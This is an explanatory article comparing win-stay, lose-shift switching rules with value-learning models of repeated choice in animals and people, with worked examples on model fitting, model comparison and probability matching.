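# Win-stay, lose-shift and other simple switching rules as rivals to value learning in animal and human choice

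## Switching rules and learned values: the two kinds of model

Animals and people often choose repeatedly between options whose rewards are uncertain. A bat may return to one feeder or try another, and a gambler may stay at a slot machine or move on. Psychologists, neuroscientists and behavioural ecologists describe such choices with two kinds of model. In a *value-learning model*, the chooser keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth, adjusts it a little after every outcome, and tends to pick the option with the highest estimate. This is the standard account, and papers often call it reinforcement learning (RL). A chooser who follows a *switching rule* keeps no such estimate and simply moves between a few discrete choices or states. The simplest switching rule is *win-stay, lose-shift* (WSLS), which means repeating a choice that was rewarded and leaving one that was not. Researchers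 have fitted both kinds of model to the same recorded choices, and it is still unclear what determines which one a chooser follows.

### Two tasks

In a *bandit task*, someone repeatedly chooses between options, each of which pays off with an unknown probability or amount. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In an example from Wilson and Collins (2019), *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a participant makes 1,000 choices between two machines, one that pays on 20% of plays and one that pays on 80%, guided only by the wins and misses. Such tasks are common in neuroscience, psychology and medicine (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026, *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*). In some variants, the experimenter changes the rewards during the session.

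In a *reversal task*, the better and worse options occasionally swap places without warning. The 2023 review *Expecting the unexpected* describes one that Eckstein and colleagues gave to 291 people aged 8 to 30. Participants chose between two boxes to find a coin. The correct box paid on 75% of choices and the other never paid, and the boxes swapped five to nine times over 120 trials. An empty box after a run of coins could therefore mean bad luck or a swap. A participant who switches after every miss leaves the correct box on a quarter of visits, while one who waits for several misses keeps opening the wrong box after each swap.

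### Win-stay, lose-shift

The statistician Herbert Robbins proposed WSLS for bandit problems in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined a player who chooses between two coins of unknown bias on each toss and wins a dollar for every head. Under his Rule R1, the player picks the first coin at random, keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails. Robbins offered this as an example, not as the best rule, but he proved that in the long run it costs the player at most 17.2 cents a toss compared with always tossing the better coin. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) also credits him with WSLS as a bandit algorithm. *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces the general idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1911.

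In its strict form the rule leaves nothing to chance:

P(stay | win) = 1 and P(shift | loss) = 1.

No real chooser is so regular, so modellers usually fit a noisy version with two free parameters, here called w and s:

P(stay | win) = w, and so P(shift | win) = 1 − w;

P(shift | loss) = s, and so P(stay | loss) = 1 − s.

*Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* (2023) uses this two-parameter rule for bats choosing between two feeders, and *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* (2026) uses it for people. The rule can also fit a chooser that ignores outcomes. If w is 0.9 and s is 0.1, for example, the chooser stays nine times in ten after either a win or a loss. The outcome makes no difference whenever w and s add up to 1, so a good fit is evidence for WSLS only if their sum is clearly above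 1.

Some papers use a single noise parameter, ε, but not all define it the same way. In Wilson and Collins, ε is the chance that the chooser picks at random, and half of those random picks agree with the rule. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026), ε is the chance that the chooser does the opposite of what the rule prescribes. With an ε of 0.2, the chooser therefore follows the rule 90% of the time under the first definition and 80% under the second.

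When payoffs vary in amount, researchers must also define what counts as a win. In *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise* (2016), a win is any payoff at least as high as the one before, so even a loss of money can count as a win. *Evolutionary games on graphs* instead defines a win as an average of recent payoffs that exceeds a threshold, called the aspiration level.

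### Learned values

The core of a value-learning model is the *delta rule*:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value).

The *learning rate* α lies between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what the chooser got and what it expected. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, rearrange the rule so that the new value is (1 − α) times the old value plus α times the latest reward. Repeated over trials, this makes the value a weighted average of all past rewards from that option, in which the reward from k visits before the latest has weight α(1 − α)^k. With α = 0.2, the latest reward has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. With α = 0.8, the weights are 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032, and older rewards hardly matter.

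A second formula, the *softmax*, turns values into choices. For two options A and B with values V(A) and V(B),

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(A) − V(B)))).

The *inverse temperature* β sets how strictly the chooser follows the higher value. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows without limit the chooser always takes the option with the higher value.

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had the error-correcting idea in the early 1950s. In *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (1953), they worked directly on choice probabilities, using a linear formula for how each event on a trial changes the probability of each response. They applied it to cases including rats in a T-maze and people choosing between two alternatives. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model descends from this work, but in their model the error corrects a prediction of the outcome, summed over all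 the signals present. The sum explains *blocking*, Leon Kamin's finding that an animal that already expects food after a bell learns little about a light shown together with the bell. Because the bell already predicts the food, there is no error to learn from. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, note that the model is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule of neural-network research, and trace its spread into studies of categories, social attraction and judgments of correlation.

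A bandit task has no compound signals to sum over, so it uses only the simple part of this theory. Its dominance in these tasks owes much to two other lines of evidence, recounted in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026). The first is Thorndike's law of effect, which states that actions become more frequent when they lead to pleasant outcomes and less frequent when they lead to unpleasant ones. This law alone favours neither account, since WSLS also repeats rewarded actions. The second line of evidence, from dopamine, is more specific. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that most of the midbrain dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired more after an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not respond to a fully expected one. Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons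 Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, found that the firing matched the delta rule's error term, the current reward minus a weighted average of earlier rewards, but only for outcomes better than expected.

A strict WSLS chooser has no graded expectation for an outcome to exceed, so these recordings are evidence that brains compute something like value learning. They don't show that this computation drives every choice in every task. Dudhabhate and Costa also describe many dopamine neurons whose activity does not look like a prediction error at all.

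Modellers often add *perseveration*, a tendency to repeat past choices whatever their outcomes. Wilson and Collins represent it with a *choice kernel*, which follows the delta rule with choices in place of rewards. An option's kernel moves towards 1 when the chooser picks it and towards 0 otherwise. The softmax then takes the weighted sum of value and kernel as its input. They note that with a kernel learning rate of 1 this is very similar to WSLS, but the similarity holds only after wins, because the kernel does not depend on outcomes and favours staying just as much after a loss.

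### Six trials by hand

Suppose a chooser picks A five times, wins the first three and loses the next two, then picks B and wins. The value model starts both values at 0, scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and uses α = 0.2 and β = 5. Only the chosen option's value changes. After the first win, A's value is 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. After the third win it is 0.488, and the first loss lowers it to 0.488 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.488) = 0.390. Noisy WSLS uses w = 0.9 and s = 0.8.

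| Trial | Choice and outcome | Value of A afterwards | Value of B afterwards | P(A next), value model | P(A next), noisy WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, win | 0.20 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 2 | A, win | 0.36 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 3 | A, win | 0.49 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | A, loss | 0.39 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 5 | A, loss | 0.31 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 6 | B, win | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

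As long as A is rewarded, the two models predict nearly the same choices. They first differ after the first loss, which barely lowers A's value in the value model but triggers a switch under WSLS, regardless of the three earlier wins. They differ again after trial 6, when a single win at B is enough to make WSLS repeat B but doesn't raise B's value enough for the value model to favor it.

The chooser's behaviour fits neither model throughout, because it stayed after the first loss and left after the second. Multiplying the probabilities of the choices on trials 2 to 6 gives 0.088 for the value model and 0.117 for WSLS, a difference too small to decide between them. The predictions also depend heavily on the parameters. With α = 0.8, the value model's probability of returning to A after trial 6 drops from 0.64 to 0.02, and the two models no longer disagree about that choice.

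In this common set-up, where losses score 0 and B's value starts at 0, no number of losses can bring A's value below B's. The chooser will first pick B only because of noise in the softmax.

### Where the two families meet

Raising the learning rate shortens the memory, and at α = 1 an option's value is simply its last outcome. Value learning with a learning rate of 1 is therefore similar to WSLS, though not necessarily equivalent. *Reading wild minds* (2017), on primates playing a game against a human, calls the two "almost identical".

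Value learning can almost reproduce win-stay, lose-shift, but the two differ after a loss. Suppose a model has α = 1, strict choice and starting values of 0, and updates only the chosen option. After a win at A, the values of A and B are 1 and 0, so the chooser stays. After a loss at A, both values are 0, because a strict chooser would never have left B while it was worth 1. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the chooser shifts only half the time. This is win-stay, lose-randomise, with w = 1 and s = 0.5.

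Scoring losses as −1 helps only briefly. The first loss at A sends the chooser to B, but after a loss at B, both values are −1 and the options are tied again.

Updating the option that was not chosen closes the gap. If a loss at A sets A to 0 and B to 1, and a win sets A to 1 and B to 0, a chooser that always takes the higher-valued option follows WSLS exactly. *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning* (2024), a study of children, defines its WSLS model this way. The scoring of losses still matters. In one model in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), the two values are always each other's negatives, so with α = 1 a reward r sets the chosen option to r and the other to −r. This is WSLS if losses are scored −1, but if they are scored 0, a loss sets both values to 0 and the options tie again.

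Whether the opposite update makes sense depends on the task. When people guess which of two lights will come on, a wrong guess shows that the other light was correct, so every trial informs the chooser about both. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017) notes that in such a task its value models turn into strict WSLS when only the latest outcome counts and exploration stops. In a reversal task with one good and one bad option, a miss at A is still evidence for B, though weaker. If the options' payoffs are unrelated, a miss at A gives no evidence about B.

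The overlap extends to the noisy versions. With α = 1, opposite updating and wins scored 1 against 0, the softmax gives the same probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), for staying after a win and for shifting after a loss, which is noisy WSLS with one parameter. Adding a bonus κ for the option chosen last changes the value gap to β + κ in favour of staying after a win and β − κ in favour of shifting after a loss. Suitable values of β and κ then produce any pair of w and s strictly between 0 and 1 whose sum is at least 1. The rule in the table, with w = 0.9 and s = 0.8, corresponds to β of about 1.79 and κ of about 0.41.

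*Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* calls WSLS "value-free", and *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* (2017) calls it independent of learning. Both labels fit the formula, but they can mislead because choices alone can't confirm them. A value learner with the shortest possible memory and a tendency to repeat its choices would choose the same way.

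### Memory, policy and the moment of change

If WSLS sits at one end of a range of value models, a switching rule could be discrete in three senses, and a model can be discrete in one sense but not another.

One difference is memory. Robbins compared a rule that ignores the past, a rule that uses only the last toss, and rules that use every toss so far. A WSLS chooser needs to remember only which of four situations just occurred (A won, A lost, B won, B lost), whereas a delta-rule chooser stores a continuous value for each option. Some rules fall between the two because they have a few more states than WSLS, such as leaving an option only after two misses in a row. Modellers call a chooser of this kind a *finite-state controller*, which has a few internal states and moves between them with probabilities that depend on its last action and the outcome. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for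 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a computer search over short programs for a 20-trial, two-option bandit, weighing each program's reward against its simplicity. The simple solutions included WSLS and strategies that keep only a partial tally of outcomes.

The policy, the step from memory to action, can be sharp or graded whatever the memory is like. Robbins's paper contains a rule with a continuous memory and a sharp policy. The player always takes the coin with the higher average so far, except on scheduled test tosses, which become rarer over time. Noisy WSLS has a four-way memory and a graded policy, which gives only the probability of each choice. Berry proved in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* (1972) that staying on a winner is right for a chooser who wants the most successes from two independent options with fixed odds, in the sense that if an option was the best choice and then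 paid, it is still the best choice. Shifting after every loss is not always right, because one loss seldom outweighs a long good record.

A chooser's preference may also change gradually over many trials or jump on a single one. Bower's *Application of model to PA learning* contrasts these possibilities for people memorising pairs of items. In the older linear model, each trial makes the correct response a little more likely. In Bower's model, the response probability takes only a few values, and on each trial the learner either acquires the pair completely, with probability c, or not at all. However, a jump in behaviour does not prove that memory is discrete, because a value learner that almost always picks the option with the higher estimate also switches on a single trial, when two slowly changing estimates cross.

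Group averages do not show the difference. If the linear model removes a fraction c of the remaining error on every trial, the error after n trials is (1 − c)^n times its starting level. If instead each learner jumps with probability c per trial, the share who have not yet jumped after n trials is also (1 − c)^n, so the two average curves coincide. Only the order of choices within a single learner can distinguish the two models.

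## How the models are tested against recorded choices

A recorded session is a list of choices and outcomes. To compare two models on it, a researcher computes the probability each model gives to the choices the animal or person made, with each choice predicted from the choices and outcomes before it. This probability is called the *likelihood*.

This comparison reuses the six-trial example (three wins at A, two losses there, then a move to B) with the same parameter values. Both models give the first choice a probability of one half, so it can be left out.

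| Choice | Value model | Natural log | Noisy WSLS | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 2: A | 0.73 | −0.31 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Trial 3: A | 0.86 | −0.15 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Trial 4: A | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Trial 5: A | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Trial 6: B | 0.17 | −1.75 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| All five (from unrounded figures) | 0.088 | −2.43 | 0.117 | −2.15 |

The likelihood is the product of the five probabilities. Researchers usually add their logs instead, because the product of many probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store. Most of each model's total comes from a single choice, trial 5 for noisy WSLS and trial 6 for the value model.

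These parameter values were arbitrary. In practice, the researcher looks for the values that maximize the likelihood. For noisy WSLS, these can be found by counting. The chooser stayed after all three wins and left after one of the two losses, so w = 1 and s = 0.5, which raises the likelihood to 0.25. The value model reaches about 0.475 with α = 0.99 and β = 1,000, so fitting reverses the ranking. The first loss cuts A's value to 0.01, but with so large a β, staying is still almost certain. The second loss cuts it to 0.0001, which makes staying and leaving about equally likely. These values are implausible for a real chooser, but five choices are too few to rule them out.

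With longer records, a different difficulty is finding the value model's best-fitting parameters. Zhu and colleagues proved that this problem is not *convex*, meaning that a search that keeps improving the fit can stop at parameters that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. This happens because the learning rate α enters the value through the powers (1 − α)^k. They make the problem convex by letting the weights on past rewards decline in any pattern. The common remedy, which Wilson and Collins recommend, is to start the search from many places and keep the best result. A careless search can bias a comparison towards WSLS, because the best w and s can always be found by counting.

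### Penalties and held-out choices

A model with more free parameters can bend further towards the data, including their accidents. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to what the person did. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing. The two usual corrections add a penalty for each parameter. With k parameters, T choices and a maximum likelihood of L, Akaike's criterion and the Bayesian information criterion are

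AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

BIC = k ln T − 2 ln L,

and the model with the lower score wins. Over 1,000 choices, ln T is 6.9, so BIC charges more than three times as much per parameter as AIC. Suppose the contest is between WSLS with one noise parameter and a four-parameter model that combines learned values with perseveration. The larger model has to raise the log-likelihood by 3 to win on AIC and by 10.4 to win on BIC. If it raises it by 6, the two criteria name different winners.

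AIC tends to select overly complex models. In a long record, it keeps a single useless parameter about 16% of the time, and more data don't reduce that rate. BIC does so less and less often as T grows, but in a short or noisy record it may exclude a process that is really there. Both also penalize all parameters equally. In the five-choice example, each model had two parameters, so the penalties cancelled, even though the value model could reach a likelihood that noisy WSLS could not.

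*Cross-validation* compares models without counting their parameters. The researcher fits each model to part of the record and scores its predictions of the remaining choices. A sequence of choices is hard to divide this way. A value model needs the outcomes leading up to a held-out choice, so neighbouring trials in the two parts are not independent. If the researcher holds out the end of the session instead, a model that is right for the first half may look wrong because the chooser changed strategy halfway through. Held-out scores also depend on which people and tasks supplied the test data. A model can predict the next choice well for a participant whose earlier choices were used to fit it, but predict a new participant's choices poorly.

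### Fitting data from a known source

These scores are of little use if the experiment can't distinguish between the models. Researchers check this in advance with *model recovery*. They simulate choices from each model, fit all the models to every simulated record, and count how often the model that produced the data scores best.

Wilson and Collins simulated five models on their two-machine task, 100 times each, and used BIC to choose the best model for each simulated record. The models were random choice, noisy WSLS, a delta rule with softmax, a choice kernel (the running record of past choices that represents perseveration), and the delta rule and kernel combined. When the simulated choices were very noisy, the last three models were hard to distinguish, and they chose the combined model for only 30% of the records it had generated. With less noise, they identified the correct model much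 more often. Researchers should therefore simulate with parameters like those fitted to the real participants, because models that look distinct at one noise level may be inseparable at another.

The same simulations also show how likely a winning model is to have produced the data. Random choice won on all of its own records, but it also won on many produced by other models. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, a win for random choice means only a 54% chance that it produced the data. The chance is highest for the combined model, at 97%, even though that model was the hardest to recover.

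Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues developed a related procedure, *parametric bootstrap cross-fitting*, in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004). It measures how well each of two models can imitate the other and then moves the threshold for victory accordingly. Schultheis and Singhaniya (2015), in *Decision Criteria for Model Comparison Using the Parametric Bootstrap Cross-Fitting Method*, describe the steps:

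1. Choose parameter values for model A and simulate a record from it.
2. Fit both models to that record and note the difference in fit.
3. Repeat many times, which gives the spread of differences to expect when A is true.
4. Do the same with model B as the source.
5. Find out which of the two spreads makes the difference seen in the real data more likely, and select that model.

Suppose a value model fits better than WSLS by about 8 log units on records simulated from the value model, and by about 2 on records simulated from WSLS, because it is so flexible. If it fits a real participant better by 2.5, an ordinary comparison favors the value model, but cross-fitting favors WSLS because 2.5 is closer to 2 than to 8, provided that the differences vary by similar amounts in the two sets of simulations.

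The parameters used in the simulations can come from fits to the real data or from ranges fixed beforehand. Schultheis and Singhaniya used fixed ranges because earlier work had found that the right model is selected more often that way. They also compared eight ways of doing the last step. The best general choice was to take the simulated differences nearest to the real one and see which model had produced most of them.

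Cross-fitting always selects one of the two candidate models, even if the participant used neither. If the difference in fit on the recorded choices lies far outside the ranges simulated from both models, the participant may have used some other process, but another process can also produce a difference within those ranges.

### Letting the fitted model play

Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin argued in 2017 that a fitted model should reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain, as well as score well. Wilson and Collins retell their example, in which a researcher fits WSLS and a choice kernel to the choices of a simulated value learner in a reversal task. The choice kernel fits better, but when it performs the task on its own, it cannot reverse because rewards do not affect it.

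The kernel fits better because the likelihood scores each choice separately, given the chooser's actual history. When the value learner switches options, the kernel mispredicts the first few choices of the new option but then picks up the new habit from the recorded choices. In simulation, the model's predictions depend on its own earlier choices instead.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a chooser stays on 95% of trials after 70 wins and on 80% after 30 losses. A rule that always repeats the last choice, with some noise, predicts 90.5 of the 100 choices correctly and has a log-likelihood of −31.4. WSLS with a single noise parameter predicts only 72.5 correctly and has a log-likelihood of −58.8. The repetition rule fits much better even though it ignores outcomes and the chooser switches four times as often after a loss as after a win. Noisy WSLS with separate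 w and s fits best, at −28.9, with w = 0.95 and s = 0.20. These sum to 1.15, and a sum of 1 would mean that outcomes had no effect on staying, so most of this model's success also comes from repetition.

For this reason modellers also compare simulated and real behaviour on measures that can be calculated without a model, such as the rate of staying after a win and after a loss, or the number of trials before a chooser switches after a reversal. In the Palminteri example, WSLS switches after a reversal and the kernel does not, but the poorer fit of WSLS still counts against it. Wilson and Collins take this conflict as a sign that a better model than either probably exists.

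A fitted model can also perform better than the agent whose choices it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins simulated an agent that had to learn which of three actions was correct for each of three pictures, but could not see the pictures. They then fitted its choices with a model that could see them. The model gave these choices a higher likelihood than those of an agent simulated from the same model, because the blind agent happened to be less noisy. The mistake appeared only when the fitted model was itself simulated and learned far better than the blind agent had. Likelihood per choice is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is right, because a noisy agent's choices will have a low likelihood even under the correct model.

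### When people differ

A group may contain some people who follow WSLS and others who learn values. The simplest way to choose a model for the group is to add up each model's scores across people, but this assumes that everyone uses the same model. If WSLS fits 19 people better by 1 log unit each, and value learning fits one person better by 30, the total favours value learning by 11 because of that one person.

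*Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* (Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues, 2019) treats each person's model as unknown and estimates the probability that each model produced that person's choices. A model's average probability over the group is its *model frequency*, an estimate of how common the model is. The probabilities also weight each person's contribution to the group's parameter estimates, so someone who almost certainly follows win-stay, lose-shift has little influence on the average learning rate.

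Papers often report an *exceedance probability*, the probability that one model is more common in the population than any other. It is easy to mistake for the share of people the model describes. If WSLS describes 60% of a large sample and value learning describes the rest, the exceedance probability for WSLS can be close to 1. A stricter version, the *protected exceedance probability*, allows for the possibility that the models are equally common and the apparent lead is due to chance. Neither version accounts for a person who uses both rules in one session.

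### Why averages cannot decide

As the comparison with Bower's model showed, a group's average learning curve cannot distinguish gradual learners from all-or-none learners when every trial teaches the same response. The two kinds of learner also produce the same average curve when some trials teach one response and others teach the other.

Imagine a chooser with two states, L and R, who always picks the option that matches the state. After a signal in favour of R, a chooser in L jumps to R with probability ε, and one already in R stays there. Let p be the probability of being in R before the signal. Afterwards,

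new p = p + ε(1 − p).

This is the delta rule with learning rate ε and a reward of 1. A signal for L gives new p = p − εp = p + ε(0 − p), which is the same rule with a reward of 0. So whenever a whole group receives the same sequence of signals, the share of jumpers in R follows the same path as a gradual learner's value, although each jumper is always in either L or R.

With ε = 0.2 and everyone starting in L, three signals for R bring the share of jumpers in R to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, the same values option A reached after one, two and three wins in the worked example. Gradual learners pick R with a probability equal to their current value, so after two signals 36% of both groups pick R. After the third signal, jumpers who had just picked L pick R with probability 0.2, and those who had just picked R pick it again with certainty. Gradual learners pick R with probability 0.488 whichever option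 they had just picked. The overall share picking R is still the same in both groups, since 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.488.

Psychologists were arguing over whether learning is sudden or gradual long before anyone fitted bandit models. In 1932 I. Krechevsky reported that rats learning a discrimination chose systematically before they solved it. A rat might go left for a long stretch and then choose by brightness, as if trying one "hypothesis" after another. Kenneth Spence replied in 1936 that gradual learning could produce the same stretches. In his theory, every reward slightly strengthened all the cues present, and a side preference would last until the correct cue had grown strong enough to overcome it.

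The two theories differ over what an animal has learned before it solves the problem. Swapping the correct and incorrect cues before then should set the learner back if strength builds up gradually, but not if the learner is still testing wrong hypotheses. Gordon Bower and Thomas Trabasso ran this test on students in the 1960s, reversing the correct answers in a sorting task after errors made before the solution. These students made no more errors before solving the problem than others whose correct answers stayed the same, which is strong evidence for all-or-none learning in that task. The result doesn't show whether learning is also all-or-none in rats, or in tasks where even the best option often goes unrewarded.

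In 2004, C. R. Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined individual animals' records from several conditioning experiments and found that most animals went abruptly from little responding to nearly their full rate. The smooth learning curve in textbooks came from averaging animals that had made this change at different times. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* (2016) reports a similar pattern in 20 rodents. Most of their transitions took about 10 to 20 trials, and some took hardly more than one. Each estimate used a window of 19 trials, so the method may account for part of that length. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* (2026) studied two monkeys learning which hand to release for each picture. The monkeys typically went from mixed responses to near-perfect ones in almost a single step.

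A *backward learning curve* can recover such jumps from group data. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (2015) credits the idea to Hayes and illustrates it with simulated learners who all improve suddenly, but at different times. Their ordinary average rises smoothly. The backward curve aligns the learners at the block where each began a long run above 83% correct, and the sudden rise reappears. However, gradual learners with noisy scores will also show a step, because the researcher has picked that block for its high score, knowing that earlier performance was lower. Researchers should therefore run the same alignment on simulated gradual learners for comparison.

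Sudden learning is not universal either. *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* (2025) compared a task that people could solve with a rule and one that required them to memorise each item. The average learning curves were nearly identical, but individuals stayed at chance for many trials in the rule task before suddenly solving it, while they improved gradually in the memory task.

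### Do earlier outcomes still count?

The comparison between jumpers and gradual learners leads to a sharper test. A WSLS chooser remembers only the last choice and its outcome, so

P(next choice | whole history) = P(next choice | last choice, last outcome).

Under win-stay, lose-shift, the next choice depends only on the last choice and its outcome. Under value learning, earlier outcomes also matter. The log odds of choosing A over B are β(V(A) − V(B)), and a reward from A received k visits before the latest one adds βα(1 − α)^k to them. Researchers can therefore compare trials that follow the same recent choices and the same last outcome, and check whether an earlier outcome changes the next choice.

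Suppose a value learner with α = 0.2 and β = 5 values A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, then visits A twice. If it wins and then loses, A's value rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.48, and the learner stays with probability 0.60. If it loses both times, A's value falls to 0.4 and then 0.32, and the learner stays with probability 0.40. A WSLS chooser with s = 0.8 stays with probability 0.20 in both cases. With enough data, a researcher can regress choices on many past outcomes at once. Under WSLS, only the latest outcome should have a nonzero weight, while under a simple delta rule the weights should shrink by a constant factor with each visit further back.

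The test has little power when the learning rate α is very low or very high. The effect of the outcome before last is proportional to α(1 − α), which is greatest at α = 0.5. At α = 0.05 or 0.95, with β = 5, that outcome shifts a 50% chance of staying by only about 6 percentage points. Comparing long runs of wins with long runs of losses helps reveal a slow learner, but nothing helps with a very fast one, because its behaviour approaches that of a switching rule.

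Pooling data across people can make earlier outcomes seem to affect choices even when everyone responds only to the latest one. Suppose everyone follows noisy WSLS, but half the group shifts after 90% of losses and the other half after 10%. After a win, a stay and then a loss, 50% of people shift. After a loss, a stay and another loss, only 18% do, because most of those who stayed after the first loss belong to the half that seldom shifts. Researchers therefore have to test each person's data separately and watch for people whose habits drift during a session.

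Perseveration requires a similar precaution. A chooser with a lasting habit is influenced by its earlier choices even if it forgets their outcomes, so the sequences compared must contain the same choices and differ only in their outcomes.

If earlier outcomes do affect choice, that rules out both strict and noisy WSLS, but not every switching rule. The rule of leaving after two misses in a row remains possible, as does any finite-state controller whose hidden state the last choice doesn't reveal. To distinguish these from value learning, researchers have to look at how the influence of earlier outcomes fades. Under the two-miss rule, a win removes the influence of all earlier outcomes, whereas in a delta-rule model it only reduces their weight.

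### How predictable are choices at all?

Even the winning model usually leaves many choices unexplained. The softmax accounts for these as noise in value models, and w and s do so in noisy WSLS. This noise may be chance or a pattern missing from the model. Wilson and Collins simulated value learners with a preference for one side, then fitted their choices with and without a term for that preference. Without the term, the estimates of both the learning rate and β were much worse.

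A neural network can help estimate how much pattern a simple model leaves unexplained, because it can learn almost any relation between past events and the next choice without anyone specifying that relation. If the network predicts held-out choices much better than the simple model, the simple model fails to capture some of the pattern. If it does no better, the remaining variation may be close to unpredictable from the recorded history, though a better network or more data could change that conclusion.

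Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, applied this idea to 169,376 games of the *Horizon Task* played by 1,392 people aged 10 to 74. In each game the participant chooses between two slot machines with different average payoffs. The experimenter dictates the first four choices to control what the player has seen, and the player then has either one free choice or six. Trying the less promising machine can help with later choices only in the six-choice games, where people's first free choice is also more variable. The researchers asked whether this extra variability is random or follows a pattern that the usual model does not capture.

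The usual model, a logistic formula, uses the difference in average payoff seen so far, a bonus for the less familiar machine, a side preference and a noise parameter. Luo and colleagues compared it with seven kinds of network. When the networks were given each player's identity, all seven fitted held-out choices better than the logistic model did. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the choices players made rose from 0.58 under the logistic model to 0.65 under the best network. Even a network with two hidden units beat the logistic model.

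The difference between short and long games hardly changed. The table gives the share of first free choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Information used | Method | One free choice | Six free choices | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players pooled | Logistic | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| All players pooled | Networks, mean | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Each player separately | Logistic | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
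| With player identity | Networks, mean | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| First game only | Logistic | 88.1% | 76.7% | 11.3 |
| First game only | Networks, mean | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |

Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks found some pattern in the long games, because the gap between long and short games narrowed in the last two comparisons. The figures give this little support. With player identity the gap shrank by a tenth of a point, and in the first game it shrank because the networks predicted the short games much worse than the logistic model did. The main result is firmer, since a gap of 5.4 points remained even when the networks also carried over information from earlier games. Within the long games, choices became more predictable as fewer remained, which one would expect if people vary their choices more when they have time to use what they learn.

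This doesn't prove that the choices are random, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The networks had no data on where people looked, how they fidgeted or how alert they were, and any of these might have determined a choice that seemed arbitrary. The study also didn't fit a WSLS model, so it doesn't show whether WSLS or value learning explains the choices better.

If even a flexible network cannot predict much of the variability, a modest likelihood is no reason by itself to reject a softmax model or noisy WSLS. Modellers also should not assume that the amount of noise is fixed, because the same people were less predictable when they had more choices ahead of them. A single β, or a single w and s, fitted to a whole experiment may therefore average over real changes in how people choose. A change in noise can be mistaken for a change in the rule if only one of the competing models has a free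 parameter that can account for it.

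## People guessing which of two events comes next

In a *binary prediction task*, a participant guesses on every trial which of two events will happen, such as which of two bulbs will light up, and then sees the answer. One event is more common than the other, and the order is random. If the common event happens on 70% of trials, the best policy is *maximizing*, which means predicting it every time. Most people instead predict it on roughly 70% of trials, which psychologists call *probability matching*. A matcher is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials, compared with 70% for a maximizer. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about why people match when maximizing would make them right more often.

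Matching looks like a sign that people have estimated the probabilities. However, strict WSLS produces the same behaviour without estimating anything.

### Matching without an estimate

Suppose options 1 and 2 pay with probabilities p1 and p2. A strict WSLS chooser leaves an option only after a miss, so it leaves option 1 on a fraction 1 − p1 of visits and option 2 on a fraction 1 − p2. Over a long session, moves in the two directions must balance. If x is the share of choices that go to option 1, then

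x(1 − p1) = (1 − x)(1 − p2), and so

x = (1 − p2) / ((1 − p1) + (1 − p2)).

When the two options have reward chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the chooser takes the better option on 0.8 of trials and earns a reward on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of all trials. Always taking the better option would earn a reward on 0.80 of trials.

In a prediction task, exactly one of the two events happens, so p1 and p2 add up to 1 and the formula reduces to x = p1. The chooser repeats a correct guess and switches after a wrong one, so every guess copies the last outcome, and guesses and outcomes have the same frequencies. This match depends on the chances adding up to 1. In a bandit task with chances of 0.8 and 0.6, the same chooser picks the better option two thirds of the time.

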